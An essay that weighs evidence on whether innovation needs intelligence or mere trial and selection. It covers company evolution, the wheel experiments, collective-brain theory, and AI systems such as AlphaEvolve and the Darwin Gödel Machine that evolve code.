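One reader listed several less impressive explanations for kindness. People are often kind because it benefits them. They may also extend to strangers an instinct that evolved among relatives, or help others because someone has manipulated them. Helping relatives is the clearest case. Siblings share about half their genes, so a gene that leads an animal to die saving three siblings saves 1.5 copies of itself on average and loses one. The gene can spread without any process working at the level of society.

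Altruism is a better example of something that is hard for selection to produce. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, a third post from 2007, Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" whose carrier saves the whole species from extinction. The gene doesn't become more common, because animals without it benefit just as much. People can solve such problems with foresight. For example, a town that expects a flood can tax everyone to build a wall.

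### Whether companies evolve

The objection's other example is the market. Yudkowsky argued that competition between companies isn't enough to build complicated designs. His conditions for building them include things that replicate, differ from one another, and leave different numbers of copies, all of which affect how much selection there is. For selection to accumulate, the differences that lead to more copies must also pass faithfully to later generations, new individuals must often replace old ones, and all this must continue through many generations.

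He used an equation by the geneticist George Price:

change in the average of a trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

The covariance is large when individuals differ a lot in both the trait and their success, and owe their success to the trait or to something that goes with it. Suppose half the bakeries in a city open early and grow by 10% in a year, while the other half open late and shrink by 10%. The covariance is 0.05, so the early bakeries' share of the bread rises from 50% to 55%.

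This works only if bakeries keep their habits. If they do, early bakeries will have 99% of the market after about 23 years. If instead half of all bakeries, whatever their size, choose their hours each year by tossing a coin, the early bakeries' share will stop rising at about 55%. Selection will be just as strong every year, but the coin tosses will undo most of its effect before the next round.

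Yudkowsky thought companies were like the forgetful bakeries. Much of a company's character comes from its senior managers, who can't be copied into a new subsidiary. DNA is copied with about one error per 100 million letters, but a company's descendant four generations later may hardly resemble it. He also thought that even if companies could copy themselves perfectly, they would have evolved for at most ten generations.

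He accepted that bad companies go bankrupt, so the survivors tend to be competent. But removing the failures once doesn't build anything, which he illustrated with stars. We are more likely to see stars that burn for a long time because the others have gone, yet nobody expects stars to evolve complicated organs for burning longer.

Yudkowsky's last argument is that people supply companies' complex designs and that bankruptcy adds only a handful of bits of information. If half of all companies fail in each generation, survival supplies one bit per generation. Ten generations supply ten bits, enough to pick one design from about a thousand. A full description of a modern company, with its software, contracts and machines, would take vastly more.

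But the number of bits doesn't measure their value. If engineers design two cars in great detail and drivers buy only one of them, the drivers have supplied a single bit, but it may be worth more to the maker than any other fact about either car. This is Hayek's point that competition is a way to discover what customers want. Yudkowsky's argument shows that people write the designs, but not how often they would choose the right one without a market.

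### Copying without offspring

Economists had already suggested how markets could evolve without companies reproducing. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by different roads. Only one road has petrol stations, so an economist who knows which one can predict where travellers will still be driving later, even though they chose their roads at random. Alchian thought an economist could similarly predict which kinds of firm would survive, without assuming that their owners knew how to maximise profit. To survive, a firm only needs to make a profit, which it may do by luck.

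The travellers illustrate the kind of one-off selection that Yudkowsky compared with stars. But Alchian also proposed a form of inheritance, in which firms imitate others that seem successful. Imitation corresponds to heredity, and innovation to mutation. Imitators sometimes make mistakes, which occasionally turn out to be improvements.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed this idea in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They proposed that the counterpart of a gene is a *routine*, a regular way of doing something, such as setting prices, training staff or deciding which research to fund. Routines can outlast the people who follow them, because new employees learn them from existing ones. In Nelson and Winter's models, profitable firms expand and so spread their routines, while firms that do badly search for better routines by changing their own or copying a competitor's.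 When they simulated an economy of such firms, its growth looked broadly like that of the United States in the first half of the twentieth century.

This answers much of Yudkowsky's argument about generations. A company may have had few ancestors, but a routine such as double-entry bookkeeping has passed between firms for over 500 years. Imitation can also be far quicker than reproduction. Yudkowsky himself noted that a business with high returns soon attracts investors and imitators, whereas a gene spreads slowly. He compared the gene's spread to Henry Ford having to sell each car to pay for the parts of slightly more than one new car.

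But imitation is often slow and inaccurate. When a reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that companies copy one another's successful ideas, another replied that W. Edwards Deming and others had tried to introduce statistical quality control into American factories from the 1930s to the mid-1980s, and few companies adopted it. Nelson and Winter also thought that a firm may struggle to reproduce its own routines in a new factory, because its employees can't fully explain what they do.

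Imitation and search also require intelligence. An owner who copies a rival has to guess which habits made the rival successful, and an owner who looks for a better routine usually has some idea where to look. In Nelson and Winter's theory, people imitate and search with limited knowledge and often settle for something good enough. With better judgment, firms would copy fewer useless habits and waste less time on unpromising changes.

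### Better firms or improved firms

Economists have measured how much productivity growth comes from competition between businesses and how much from businesses improving themselves. They average the productivity of the factories or shops in an industry, weighting each by its share of the industry. This average can rise because individual factories improve, because production moves to the better ones, or because new factories replace worse ones.

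In *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan applied this method to American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987. They found that productivity, adjusted for the labour, capital and materials that factories used, rose by about 10% over the decade.

| Source of growth | Share of the total |
| --- | --- |
| Factories improved, counted at their original size | 48% |
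| Production moved to factories that were already better | −8% |
| Factories that improved also gained market share | 34% |
| New factories replaced ones that closed | 26% |

The 34% could count as either improvement or selection, since those factories became better and customers then bought more from them. Competition between factories produced 52% of the growth if all of the 34% counts as selection, and 18% if none of it does. With another common method, which averages each factory's size over the decade, the figure is about 35%.

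Shops were very different. In a later study of American retailing in the 1990s, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that almost all growth in labour productivity came from new shops replacing much less productive ones. This is weaker evidence for the objection than it seems, because much of the replacement happened within firms, as companies opened some shops and closed others. A chain that opens its hundredth branch copies a plan much more faithfully than most companies copy a rival. Retailing thus comes closest to meeting Yudkowsky's condition of faithful copying, but its managers draw up the plan and decide where to copy it.

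Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow (2019), in *How Destructive Is Innovation?*, studied nearly all of the US private economy outside farming between 1983 and 2013. They concluded that most growth came from existing firms, and that firms contributed more by improving their own products than by replacing other firms' products. They couldn't observe these improvements directly, so they inferred them from patterns of job gains and losses at firms.

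None of these studies measures how much intelligence contributes. A factory may improve because an engineer understood a problem or because a worker tried something at random, and a new factory may be better because its owners planned well or because they were the lucky ones among many. In these figures, competition between firms is a large source of growth in some industries and a smaller one in others. TJ's description of weak companies giving way to strong ones leaves out much of what happens in a market, including most of what happens inside the companies.

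### Who designs the variants

TJ conceded in *Explaining intelligence* that "new designs for companies are created by human beings". The same is true of products. Natural selection can start from random copying errors, but customers choose among telephones that people have designed. Those designers had already ruled out almost all possible arrangements of metal and glass before any telephone reached a shop.

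Markets are therefore evidence that intelligent people often can't tell which of their designs will succeed, but poor evidence that design can do without intelligence. TJ was right to stress how many new companies fail, and *On The Origin of Wealth* reports Eric Beinhocker's view that most long-term business planning is futile because markets are so complex. His remedy was to build institutions that evolve more effectively, but designing those institutions also takes foresight, though of a more modest kind.

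Foresight also lets people pay for a design with no immediate use because of what it might later become, which natural selection cannot do. In another post from that month, TJ welcomed a proposed reactor that would use nuclear fusion to destroy radioactive waste. Companies could sell this service while they improved their fusion technology, so each step would pay for the next, much as each stage of an evolving eye has to be useful. But TJ also supported ITER, the large international fusion project, which governments have to fund for decades before anyone can build a commercial power station.

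If people design the variants, one way better designers could make markets work faster is by having fewer failures. Suppose one new product in ten succeeds, and each success is worth 5% more to customers than the product it replaces. Perfect foresight could make all ten succeed, so progress would be up to ten times as fast with the same number of launches. Going any faster with improvements of the same size would require companies to launch products more often, which might require more factories or more patient customers.

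The other is to design products that are more than 5% better. The tenfold limit doesn't apply here, because it comes from the number of failures, not the quality of the successes. A market in which customers always have the final say could still improve much faster with better designs. The objection therefore needs evidence that greater intelligence would not produce much better designs, and the success of markets doesn't provide it. Such evidence could come from cases in which people made something much better without understanding why it worked.

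## Whether inventors understand what they improve

Researchers have long argued about whether people understood the early tools they improved. On the *cognitive niche* view, people could make bows and kayaks because they reason about cause and effect better than other animals do. On the *cultural niche* view, even a bow has too many interacting features for anyone to work out, and good designs come from people copying tools that work and keeping the occasional improvement. This second view is close to TJ's objection, applied to prehistory.

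### The wheel experiment

Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested the cultural niche view in an experiment in Lille, published in 2019. Each participant tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes with a weight on each, and participants could set each weight at any of 12 distances from the axle, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. They chose an arrangement on a computer, and an experimenter moved the real weights and released the wheel.

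The wheel's speed depends on how easily it spins and how good a start it gets. It spins more easily if the weights are close to the axle, but it gets a better start if the top weight, and perhaps the one on the downhill side, is further out than the others. The fastest wheel is therefore a compromise.

The participants worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first person could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Pay depended partly on how well the next person did. After the five attempts, each participant looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that neither would.

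Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, which cut the descent from about 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains made roughly 70% of the possible improvement. The average score on the test of understanding was 4.6 out of ten in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth. Guessing at random would average 3.3, so participants had some understanding of the wheel, although Derex says in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that "they had no clue about why it works."

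In another 14 chains, participants also passed on a written theory of up to 340 characters. The wheels in these chains improved at about the same rate, and understanding again barely changed. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles, the distance of the weights and the balance of the wheel. Another 32 received a theory about one of the two, and 18 received something irrelevant. People who inherited a theory about one principle mostly tried wheels that fitted it. They then did better than others on test questions about that principle and worse on the rest.

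Olivier Morin, a researcher not involved in the experiment, told Scientific American that an imperfect understanding is still an understanding, and that "learners do not tinker at random". Participants tended to avoid arrangements that were bad in both respects. Derex and his colleagues found the same pattern in their data, and thought that people's ability to narrow the search had certainly sped up the improvement. The experiment therefore supports the fairly modest conclusion that a design can keep improving while its makers' understanding stays the same. It doesn't show what would have happened if participants had started with no understanding.

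### Better tests of understanding

A research group in Lyon suspected that the test was at fault. Its paper, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, points out that "no difference" was always the wrong answer. A participant who expected the three answers to be equally common might have chosen it for a third of the pairs. They could then have scored at most about 6.7 however well they understood the wheel, which could have hidden an improvement.

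Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the apparatus, wrote new tests without that option, and added people who took the test but never used the wheel. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, they reported that this time understanding increased along with speed. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) also reported an increase in understanding, even though participants passed on only partial or degraded information.

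*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024) reports a third version, which Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran in Gothenburg with 90 people. They also criticised all three versions. They measured understanding in two ways, and the results conflicted. Scores on the paired-wheel test had no relation to how fast a person's wheels were. But when they graded the written theories from 0 to 4, the grades rose over the first four generations, and people with better theories had faster wheels. They concluded that the paired-wheel test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

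Högberg and colleagues also had wider doubts about the experiment. Participants moved sliders on a screen, and many didn't notice the real wheel in front of them at first. Nearly all were students who had learned some physics at school. Högberg and colleagues think such experiments measure what people do but reveal little about how they think, and even less about how people thought in the Stone Age. In their view, learning from others and reasoning about causes developed together and can't be separated.

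These correlations cannot show whether understanding made the wheels faster, since inheriting better wheels may have helped people write better theories. An experimenter has to remove reasoning to measure what it contributes.

### Taking the reasoning away

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, did this with 900 people online, again in chains of five. Some participants adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others adjusted four sliders and saw only a payment, without knowing that it came from a wheel. In a third version, the computer shuffled the payments among all the settings. Each setting always paid the same amount, but there was no pattern to discover, so participants could only try settings at random and keep the good ones.

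In the original task, many people began by setting all four sliders at equal distances, which happens to make a fairly fast wheel. Saral and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which one weight was heavier and the aim was to make the wheel roll as slowly as possible without stopping. The table gives average payments in pence, out of a maximum of 40 per attempt.

| | Fast wheel | Slow wheel |
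| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain per generation, shuffled payments | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Gain per generation, sliders with a pattern | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Gain per generation, visible wheel | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Advantage of sliders with a pattern over shuffled payments | 11.0 | 3.9 |

Payments rose even when there was no pattern to understand, which is good evidence for the cultural niche view. But having a pattern to reason about added 3.9 pence in the slow-wheel task, about as much as four generations of blind improvement. In the fast-wheel task it added more than eight generations' worth, although the lucky starting point inflates that figure. Seeing the wheel made no reliable difference, so people apparently relied on noticing which changes raised their payments.

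In the slow-wheel task, reasoning helped mostly in the first three generations. The best settings were close to settings at which the wheel didn't roll at all, and people's ideas about what worked weren't precise enough to tell the two apart. Saral and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps people find a promising region but less with the last improvements. They add that inventing something new may require more reasoning than adjusting something that exists.

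People also fail to use much of what other people's trials could teach them. In *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* (Nakawake and Kobayashi, 2022), participants designed virtual arrowheads that could score up to 1,000. In the second of three rounds, people working alone averaged 626. Those who could look at designs better than their own averaged 822, but those who could look only at worse designs averaged 638, which was not significantly better than working alone. They studied the worse designs for just as long as the others studied the better ones. Yet in a simulation of the third round, a simple program that did the opposite of whatever had failed scored higher than one that learned alone. People seem to copy successes naturally, but a machine that also learned from failures could learn more from the same number of trials.

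Studies of real tools give similar results to laboratory experiments. The Hadza of Tanzania make powerful bows, and researchers have interviewed hunters about how the designs work. *Cultural evolution*, a commentary in *Current Biology*, takes their answers as a sign that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. Partial understanding may still help, since a hunter who understands half of what makes a bow good can avoid many bad designs.

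### The collective brain

If individuals understand so little of what they make, the knowledge must be spread among many of them. In a 2016 paper, Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich compared a society to a brain in which people are the neurons. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek et al., 2022) develops the theory. In this theory, innovations come mainly from lucky mistakes, small improvements and new combinations of old ideas, and the rate of innovation depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they learn from one another, and how much their ideas and skills differ.

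Each of these can also do harm. People in close contact may all come to think alike. Specialists know more but find it harder to work together. In a model by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, a person who can hold an amount b of knowledge reaches skill b in one subject, or b/M in each of M subjects. A small town needs a doctor who knows a little about everything, while New York can support doctors who treat only one part of the kidney, if they can send patients to one another.

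The science writer Matt Ridley made the theory popular in *The Rational Optimist* (2010). He thinks trade did for culture what sex did for evolution, by bringing together improvements that arose in different places. Nobody has to be especially clever for this to work, as long as people specialise and exchange.

If the theory is right, larger populations should have more complicated tools. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in 2010 by comparing the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early contact with Europeans. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Between these extremes, each doubling of the population corresponds to about 24% more kinds of tool. But some societies were far from this trend. Yap had 43 kinds with under 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 with 8,000. Studies of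 hunter-gatherers around the world, whose populations vary less, have tended to find that toolkits depend on climate and the risk of going hungry rather than on population.

In laboratory experiments, larger groups are better at keeping and improving complicated designs. Boyd also told Scientific American about a 2015 study in which people built virtual totem poles, using tools they first had to make with other tools. The more complicated the task, the greater the advantage of people who could learn from others over people who worked alone.

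#### Tasmania

The most disputed example is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, it had perhaps 4,000 inhabitants, with one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. Archaeologists have found that the islanders' ancestors made bone tools and ate a lot of fish, but had stopped doing both by about 3,000 years ago.

In 2004 Henrich proposed that Tasmania had too few people to keep its skills. In his model, everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but copies vary, and occasionally one is better. The average skill then changes in each generation by

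change = −α + β(0.58 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much copies vary, and N is the number of learners. With more learners, someone is more likely to surpass the teacher. The skill survives only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.58). If α is eight times β, that takes about 1,700 people. If α is nine times β, it takes about 4,600, so an island of 4,000 people could keep the first skill but would slowly lose the second, which is only slightly harder to copy.

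Critics doubt that this happened. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that Tasmanian tools were adequate for the way Tasmanians lived. Other researchers have suggested that the islanders gave up fish because fattier food such as seal was a better use of their time. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued more generally that the archaeological evidence doesn't support population size as the explanation for past changes in technology. Tasmania is also a single case, and the Europeans who described its people were often ignorant or hostile.

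Individual intelligence matters even if Henrich's model is right. A person who understands why a tool has its shape is likely to copy it more accurately, which reduces α, the copying loss. If α fell from nine times β to four and a half times, about 50 people could sustain a skill that used to need 4,600. In that case, halving α preserves the skill as well as making the population 90 times larger.

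#### Simultaneous invention

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ridley, in *How Innovation Works* (2020), counts 21 people with some claim to the light bulb by the end of the 1870s. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases and asked whether inventions were inevitable. If they are, individual inventors hardly matter, because someone else would soon have had the same idea.

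However, chance would also produce many coincidences. The sociologist Robert Merton reported 264 cases of multiple discovery, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. Suppose each possible discovery attracts successful attempts independently and at random, with an average of μ per discovery. Triples should then be μ/3 times as common as doubles, so Merton's counts imply that μ is about 0.85. At that rate, two or more people make about 21% of the possible discoveries, one person makes 36%, and nobody makes the other 43% during the period. The calculation is crude, and it predicts fewer fourfold discoveries than Merton found. Simonton, who studied such patterns in detail, also thought that chance could explain them. A long list of coincidences is therefore compatible with people missing many inventions for years, possibly including the hot-air balloon, which the Romans had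 the materials to build.

People who independently make the same discovery are also rarely of ordinary ability. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, so neither was needed to invent it, but it might not have appeared as early without anyone of their ability.

### What able individuals add

Studies of inventors can test this more directly. Philippe Aghion and colleagues linked Finnish patents to income records and to the intelligence tests young men take on entering military service. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, even compared with their brothers. Scores also mattered more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or a lawyer. Among American children who scored in the top 1% in mathematics at about 13, those near the top of that group were later more likely to hold patents than those near the bottom, with no sign that ability stopped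 helping above some level.

Ability alone isn't enough to make someone an inventor. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues traced 1.2 million American inventors through tax records. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-average incomes, and differences in early mathematics scores explained less than a third of the gap. Children who grew up near inventors in a particular field were more likely to invent something in the same field. These findings fit the idea of a collective brain very well, but even the children who gained most from such surroundings tended to be good at mathematics.

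Teams also cannot easily replace their members. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell studied American inventors whose collaborators died young. Eight years later, the survivors' patent output, weighted by citations from other patents, was about 15% lower than it would otherwise have been. If inventors were as replaceable as neurons, one death should have had a smaller effect.

Diamond criticised the recombination model for ignoring inventors' intelligence and persistence. He thinks some people go well beyond the next small step, as the title *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* suggests. The Finnish and American studies support his point about intelligence. But patents are a poor measure of leaps, and an inventor may be exceptional without understanding much theory. In an earlier book, *Openness to Creative Destruction* (2019), Diamond himself stresses how often innovators rely on hunches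 and stubborn trial and error.

Some inventions did follow from theory. James Clerk Maxwell's equations of the 1860s implied that electromagnetic waves could travel through space, and Heinrich Hertz produced them deliberately about twenty years later, before there were any radios to improve by trial and error. The steam engine is the usual example of an invention that came before the theory explaining it. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out what limits the efficiency of such engines.

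### From wheels to semiconductors and machine learning

The wheel suits trial and error unusually well. An attempt takes a minute or so, the score is accurate, and a bad wheel does no harm. Good wheels also aren't rare. Each chain tried 25 arrangements, and the best of 25 random ones would on average be in the top 4%. Selection works much less well when good designs are rare or trials are slow. A kayak is harder than a wheel in both respects, and a bad one may drown its maker, but people had many generations to improve it.

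Semiconductors are harder still. A modern chip contains billions of transistors, a small error can ruin it, and manufacturing a new design takes months. Engineers therefore reject nearly all bad designs by calculation and simulation before they make anything.

The transistor also shows how theory and trials work together. In 1945 William Shockley calculated that an electric field should control the current in a thin layer of semiconductor, but the devices didn't work. John Bardeen proposed that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field. While experimenting with ways around this, he and Walter Brattain found a different arrangement in December 1947 that amplified a signal. Within weeks, Shockley had worked out a better kind of transistor on paper, more than two years before his colleagues made a good one. He had no earlier version of it to copy, so a chain of people who only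 copied one another's last two attempts could not have designed it this way.

Machine learning is much more like the wheel. Researchers can often test a change on a small model and get a score within hours, and they keep many techniques that they can't explain. When Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced *batch normalisation* in 2015, they said it worked by keeping the inputs to each layer of a neural network stable. The technique soon became standard, but in 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues deliberately made those inputs unstable and found that networks with batch normalisation still trained well. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind most language models, published some improvements to it. He attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence", and offered no explanation of why they worked.

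Theory has sometimes come first in this field too. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter showed mathematically that networks that process long sequences were hard to train because the signal used to correct errors tends to fade as it passes back through the sequence. He and Jürgen Schmidhuber then designed the LSTM, a network that could preserve the signal.

Results about wheels therefore apply poorly to chipmaking, but fairly well to much of the software research that an intelligence explosion would need. This is a problem for the objection, because if researchers can improve AI without understanding it, an AI system needs many trials and a reliable score to improve its successors, but not a deep theory of intelligence. Those trials take computing power, so the objector can still argue that computing power will be the bottleneck, but that argument doesn't depend on whether inventors understand their inventions.

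Another limit of the experiments is that they varied what people knew, and in one case whether there was anything to know, but not how intelligent the participants were. This matters more for the intelligence explosion than for prehistory, because a mind that could consider both principles of the wheel at once and calculate the trade-off between them might find the best arrangement on its first attempt. Saral and colleagues show that human reasoning soon reaches its limits on a problem with four sliders, but a much better reasoner might get further.

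### Adding machines to the collective brain

The collective-brain theory seems to make a single superintelligent machine less important, because no single mind has ever been the source of most technology. But if a society invents more when more people exchange ideas, adding AI systems to the exchange might also speed up progress.

Ridley draws on the history of trade. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, he argued that human intelligence is collective and that people should expect the important changes to happen among machines rather than within them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, draws on computing and biology. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he describes intelligence as growing when simpler parts begin to cooperate, as cells do in a body and people do in a society. With James Evans and Benjamin Bratton, he argued in 2026 that the next intelligence explosion will resemble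 a growing city of people and machines more than one giant mind. These three still expect an explosion, though not within a single mind, whereas TJ rejected the idea of an explosion because no single mind was responsible for past inventions.

Henrich's equation gives a rough idea of how such a population would differ from a human one. Software can copy a skill perfectly, so α would be zero and no skill would disappear through bad copying. The improvement in each generation grows only with the logarithm of N, so raising the population from a thousand systems to a million would not quite double it. Shortening the generations would matter far more, because machines can pass on a skill in seconds, while a person takes years to learn a craft. The improvement is also proportional to β, the variation among the learners. A million identical copies that all tried the same thing would have a β of zero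 and learn no more than one copy. Developers would have to make the copies try different things to benefit from their number.

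## AI systems that invent by trial and selection

TJ asked why we shouldn't leave out the AI and use evolution to innovate directly. Engineers had been doing that on computers for years. In 2006, three small NASA satellites flew with an antenna that looked like a crumpled paper clip. A program had designed it by varying simulated wire shapes and keeping the ones that worked best.

Trial and selection is harder with software, because a random change to a line of code usually breaks the program, whereas a slightly different bend in a wire usually makes a slightly different antenna. Programmers who evolved code therefore had to write rules for which changes to allow. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) note in *AlphaEvolve* that such rules are hard to design and may miss important features of the problem. Their system at Google DeepMind instead uses a language model, trained on a vast amount of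 code, to propose changes that usually make sense. Such systems combine foresight with selection, and researchers can remove either one and measure how much worse the system performs.

### How the loop works

Suppose a mathematician wants to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible.

1. She writes a simple starting program and an evaluator. The evaluator runs any program, checks that no circles overlap, and returns the sum of the radii.
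2. The system picks a promising program from its archive, along with a few others as inspiration.
3. It shows these programs and their scores to a language model and asks for an improvement.
4. The model writes a change to the code, such as a new way of placing circles near the corners.
5. The evaluator scores the changed program.
6. The system adds the program and its score to the archive, and returns to step 2.

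The model supplies foresight in step 4, and selection happens in step 2, where better programs have a better chance of becoming parents.

The evolving program can be a method of searching for arrangements of circles instead of a direct description of one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on AlphaEvolve, explains the advantage. Running a language model takes a lot of computation, but once the model has written a search method, ordinary computers can run that method many times with little computation. In some runs, each method had 1,000 seconds to improve on the best arrangement so far. Early methods were good at making large improvements to poor arrangements, and later ones were good at fine adjustments.

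### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's first well-known system of this kind was FunSearch, published in December 2023. One problem it worked on resembles the card game Set, in which players look for three cards that are all alike or all different in each of four features. The largest collection without any such three has 20 cards. With eight features, the largest collection mathematicians knew of had 496 cards, and FunSearch found one with 512. It evolved one short function at a time and needed millions of samples from its language model.

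AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, can change hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of samples. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Like Strassen's method, AlphaEvolve's also works on larger grids divided into blocks. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

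Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing systems. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also made an important step in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve took days to find this speedup, work that would normally have taken engineers months.

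Gemini models proposed these changes, so this is a small but real case of recursive self-improvement. If each round cut training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds. The changes shortened training but did not make the resulting model better at finding the next improvement.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a feedback loop. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a test instead.

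The system evolves *coding agents*, each of which is a language model together with the software that gives it instructions and tools. In each round, the system chooses an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A language model reads the records of a task the agent failed and suggests one new feature. The agent adds the feature to its own code, and the system gives the new version a programming test. The system keeps every version that can still edit code.

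After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. It now had more precise editing tools, and it generated several solutions and chose the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions without parts of the process. The table includes a second test, Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
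| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent, even if its score fell | 23% | 14% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |

The second row shows the result with almost no selection. The language model still proposed up to 80 changes, but the system built on each working version, whether better or worse, and the agents hardly improved. Building only on the best agent gained almost 20 percentage points, and keeping the weaker ones as possible parents gained another ten. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. Natural selection usually can't follow such a route, but a computer with an archive can, because keeping an inferior design takes almost no resources.

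The third row is a test of whether self-improvement helps. When the starting agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed. Agents that modified themselves scored 11 points higher, which suggests that better programmers also made better improvements. However, the full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the runs in the second and third rows cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot. The Polyglot figures come from 50 tasks, and the best agent scored 30.7% on the full test.

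The system produced a new agent about every four hours, far faster than any company can train a new language model. But the language model inside the agents and the rules for choosing parents never changed. The loop could therefore improve how an agent used its model, but not the model itself.

Some successors partly remove this limit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reviews, evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and has made gains in several fields.

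### What the language model adds

Language models are most useful when an improvement requires several changes at once. In 2022 Joel Lehman and colleagues planted bugs in a short program and compared random mutations with edits by a language model. Each extra bug sharply reduced the chance that a random mutation would repair the program, but reduced the model's chance much less. If a random edit fixes a particular bug once in 1,000 tries, fixing two together takes about a million tries and fixing three takes about a billion, while a model that recognises all three bugs may need only a few tries.

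AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, which also suggests that better models need fewer attempts, though the model was only one of several changes. FunSearch gained nothing from larger language models. It gave them little except earlier solutions, whereas AlphaEvolve also provides background on the problem and detailed results. More capable models may therefore help only if they have enough information.

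A system that needs fewer trials can also use more computing time on each one. FunSearch could test a program for up to 20 minutes on one processor, so two million tests at that limit would take about 670,000 hours of computing. That would be enough for about 6,700 AlphaEvolve tests of 100 hours each.

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve to see which ones mattered. On the matrix problem, it did worse with only a small language model. It also did worse when it always gave the model the same starting program instead of the improved ones, which removes selection but keeps the model's intelligence. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar comparison on software that divides a mobile network's capacity among its users. Each version could generate up to 64 programs with the same model. The versions with selection kept improving, while repeated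 requests without selection gained little after the first few programs.

Better information can also reduce the number of trials needed. The system in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) gives the language model data on which part of a program affected which score. On 10 of 12 datasets, it took a median of 31 rounds to match the final score an earlier system reached in 100. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), a model forms a hypothesis, tests it and uses the result to choose the next test. It reached a top-ranked result with 2,100 requests to the model, while FunSearch used two million programs on a single problem. The problems and models differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. The method in *The Little Scientist* must also run its tests one after another, whereas an evolutionary search can run many at once.

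Random mutation can still compete with language models on some problems. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) searched for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. A conventional genetic algorithm did better on one measure with far fewer trials, but the search guided by a language model found better codes. The guided search screened about 200,000 candidates and found 465 distinct codes, and it used about $400 in language-model fees and 140 hours of computing.

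Much of what such systems do after their early progress is quite simple. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems. The most common change was adjusting the numbers in a program, but changes to its basic structure were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines a typical run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier.

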